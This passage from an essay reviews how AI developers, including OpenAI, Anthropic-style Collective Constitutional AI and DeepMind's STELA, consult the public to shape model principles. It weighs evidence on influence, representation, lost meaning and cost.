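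OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want the AI to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt.

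One adopted change clarified the rule on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, the old text allowed "general" persuasive content. The new text allows content about any politician, party or campaign, as long as it is for a broad audience and doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them.

OpenAI rejected one popular proposal and delayed another. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to specific audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but said it needed more research and product work first. In October 2025, the company said it would allow erotica for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral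 police of the world'*). Because OpenAI had intended to do so before the survey, the announcement is weak evidence that participants influenced the decision.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the Model Spec update of September 12, 2025 included several improvements based on the survey. OpenAI has not reported testing whether these changes affected its models' behavior. It also did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. The notes on later updates, up to August 2026, don't mention the process, although OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, that the company was investing in it.

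The survey also produced a dataset. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned participants' criteria into checklists for 986 requests. They then had 982 people, including 297 who were new to the project, rank fresh answers to some of the requests. When two answers had different checklist scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. Guessing would get 50% on either measure. Hitzig and colleagues used the checklists to compare existing GPT-5 models, so this part of the work shows that the criteria contain useful information but does not show that they changed a system.

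### Discussion in communities

OpenAI's participants each judged answers alone, without weighing one principle against another. Someone could support erotica, for instance, without considering how to keep it from children. In a discussion, people can hear about consequences they hadn't thought of.

STELA, a process developed by Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, used group discussions to find out what norms people wanted language models to follow. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes these as deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States. Four communities took part, discussing examples of language model output. A person who finds a reply condescending can explain what in her experience makes it seem that way, which a ranking would not record.

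STELA produced an account of each community's concerns. This is evidence that discussion brings out views that developers might miss, but the researchers did not train a model on the account, so the study does not show whether a system built on those views would serve the communities better. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* takes a step towards answering such questions with Samiksha, a method in which community members and subject experts together create the categories and judgements for testing health chatbots.

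### Principles from people's reasons and values

A developer may be able to use reasons that people have already written down. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person could have many possible reasons for choosing one answer over another. In one dataset, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and a rater prefers the longer of two polite replies. The rater explained that the shorter reply seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. A program given only the choice might infer instead that the rater wanted more detail.

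Bell and colleagues used language models to rewrite such explanations as general principles, group similar ones and summarise each group. They kept the principles that best predicted raters' choices. They also processed statements from the PRISM survey, in which people described how they thought AI should behave. The resulting constitution had ten principles, five from each source. For comparison, they used an earlier method to derive another constitution from the raters' choices alone.

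They then surveyed 101 people. Half of them compared the complete constitutions, and the rest rated principles one at a time.

| Question put to 51 people | Preferred reasons and values | Preferred choices alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |

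The 50 people who rated individual principles showed almost no preference. On all nine questions, including whether the principle was fair, they gave slightly higher average ratings to the principles based on choices alone, but most of these differences could be due to chance.

Both results make sense if people judge a constitution partly by what it leaves out. Almost anyone would approve of a principle about clear writing, but only someone who sees the whole list can notice that it has nothing on false or harmful information, which several participants mentioned. A developer who asks the public to approve principles one by one could therefore get high approval for the principles of a constitution that people would reject as a whole.

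The survey doesn't show that the raters' reasons improved the constitution. Only the preferred version also drew on PRISM's general statements about values, which contained far more about safety, fairness and tone. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred that version. A constitution made from choices and general values, without the reasons, might have done equally well.

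Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model on each constitution and gave both models 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers themselves judged the answers, and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the model trained on the new constitution of reasons and values, compared with 37% from the other model. The two models scored nearly the same for knowledge and social bias.

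The 101 people judged finished constitutions, but the people whose reasons and values went into those constitutions never saw them. Bell and colleagues therefore call their constitutions candidates, and say a developer should discuss them with the people concerned and get their approval before using them.

### Consultation without power

Critics doubt that such exercises give participants any power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that including people is not enough if they have no real influence on the outcome.

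Both companies made the final decisions. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote and voted on statements, but the researchers set the cutoff, merged the statements and chose the wording. Nobody asked participants to approve the constitution or the trained model. OpenAI also chose the requests that people judged, which limited what those people could object to.

The companies have reasonable grounds for rejecting some proposals. A thousand people in a survey have no mandate to make rules for everyone else, and someone ranking four answers in a few minutes can't assess the danger of mass political targeting. But developers should still explain their rejections, as OpenAI did for the two proposals it held back. They could also announce in advance which decisions are open and commit to following the results on those.

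The number of proposals a company adopts is a poor measure of participants' influence. If it adopts nine out of ten but had already planned eight of those, participation changed one decision. To measure influence, a developer could write down its plans before consulting anyone, then publish how its final decisions differ. OpenAI usefully distinguishes clarifications, which fit its existing principles, from changes of principle, and the political content change was a clarification.

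### Who takes part and who gets outvoted

Sloane and colleagues also object that much participation is unpaid work. People who press a thumbs-up button or label pictures to prove they are human improve a company's product, often without knowing it. Paying people fixes part of this problem, but paid participants can still be a narrow group. OpenAI's survey excluded everyone who couldn't read English. Huang and colleagues turned away people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had problems with its data. At about that time, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the population. Language models could still affect some of those people, for example if an employer used one to assess their job applications.

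Huang and colleagues recommend teaching such communities more about AI, allowing more time, and using language that suits the local context. This would widen participation but make it more expensive, and teaching people about AI could influence their answers, as an interviewer's suggestions can.

Even in a representative sample, the majority can outvote a minority. Group-aware consensus stops group A from imposing a principle that most of group B rejects, but it protects only the groups that the software finds, and the software found two. In the earlier example, a statement passed because 86% of each group agreed with it. The other 14%, about 150 people, could all belong to the same religious or ethnic minority and still be unable to block it. The researchers couldn't balance their sample by race because the recruitment company didn't track it.

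Besides recruiting extra members of a minority, a developer can hold a separate vote for them or let them set their own defaults. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will suit everyone and suggests it may offer several. Different defaults work for tone or religious etiquette, but no tailoring to the user can settle questions that affect other people.

Polarisation was low in Huang and colleagues' vote. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. This is reassuring, but general statements tend to attract agreement. People who want a respectful AI may still disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful.

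### What gets lost on the way to training data

Each step from a person's statement to a trained model can alter its meaning. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants wrote rules for what the AI should or shouldn't do, and Huang and colleagues turned these into comparisons between answers, which are not equivalent to the rules. Suppose people agree that the AI should never give medical advice without urging the user to see a doctor. If neither of two answers mentions a doctor, both break the rule, but training still requires that one be preferred. The principles can also conflict, and the researchers left the model to resolve those conflicts.

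Summarizing people's criteria can lose more of what they meant. For one version of the CoVal checklists, a language model helped reduce each set of criteria to at most four that were compatible and highly rated. In one request, a parent wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the resulting checklist, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would consider that claim an opinion, whether or not they agreed with it.

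The fuller version keeps conflicting criteria, but its weights are debatable because one person's strong wish can count as much as the milder wish of 16 people. Each criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only its author has rated a newly written criterion, so if she gave it 8 out of 10, it counts for 8. A criterion that 16 people rated 4 on average also counts for 4 × 2 = 8.

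Bell and colleagues' method has a similar problem with general values. It ranks groups of statements higher when they are closer in meaning, which it uses as a rough sign of consensus. Three people who wrote almost the same sentence could outrank 300 who expressed a common concern in different ways. Bell and colleagues say that these scores don't measure support.

They answer the general objection by arguing that written principles can at least be inspected. A participant can read a constitution and complain that it misrepresents her, which she can't do with the millions of parameters in a reward model. But a model may not follow even an accurate constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this either.

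Participants could help test whether a principle changes a model's answers. A developer would train one model with the principle and one without it, then show their answers side by side to the people who had voted for the principle. If they couldn't tell which model followed it, their vote had no visible effect. Testing all 95 ideas this way would be expensive, but the developer could test the ten that people cared about most.

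### Cost and reach

These projects reached fewer people than some ordinary rating projects, but not vastly fewer. *Community Alignment*, a dataset of ratings in five languages, has about 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people, an average of at most about 67 each. OpenAI's survey had about 1,000 participants. Each ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, so a participant who reviewed 5 to 20 requests supplied 30 to 120 comparisons.

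Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI published the cost of consulting the public, but the earlier example of 10,000 ratings for $5,000 allows a rough comparison. Huang and colleagues paid the raters who tested their models at least $15.50 an hour. At that rate, $5,000 would pay for about 320 hours, enough for 970 people to vote for 20 minutes each or for 40 people to spend a full working day in discussion.

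Staff time adds to this, and it grows with the number of participants when they write freely. If a moderator spent two minutes on each of the 1,127 statements in Collective Constitutional AI, moderation alone would take almost a week of full-time work. Language models can now do much of the sorting. OpenAI found that its researcher-led method would not work well with many more participants, but that handing the process to models could make it harder for people to understand and trust.

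A developer can split the budget between approaches. She could pay eight affected people $1,000 in total to each spend a day deciding which questions to ask and what would count as a bad answer. The remaining $4,000 would buy 8,000 ratings instead of 10,000, which would widen the margin of error on an average by about 12%.
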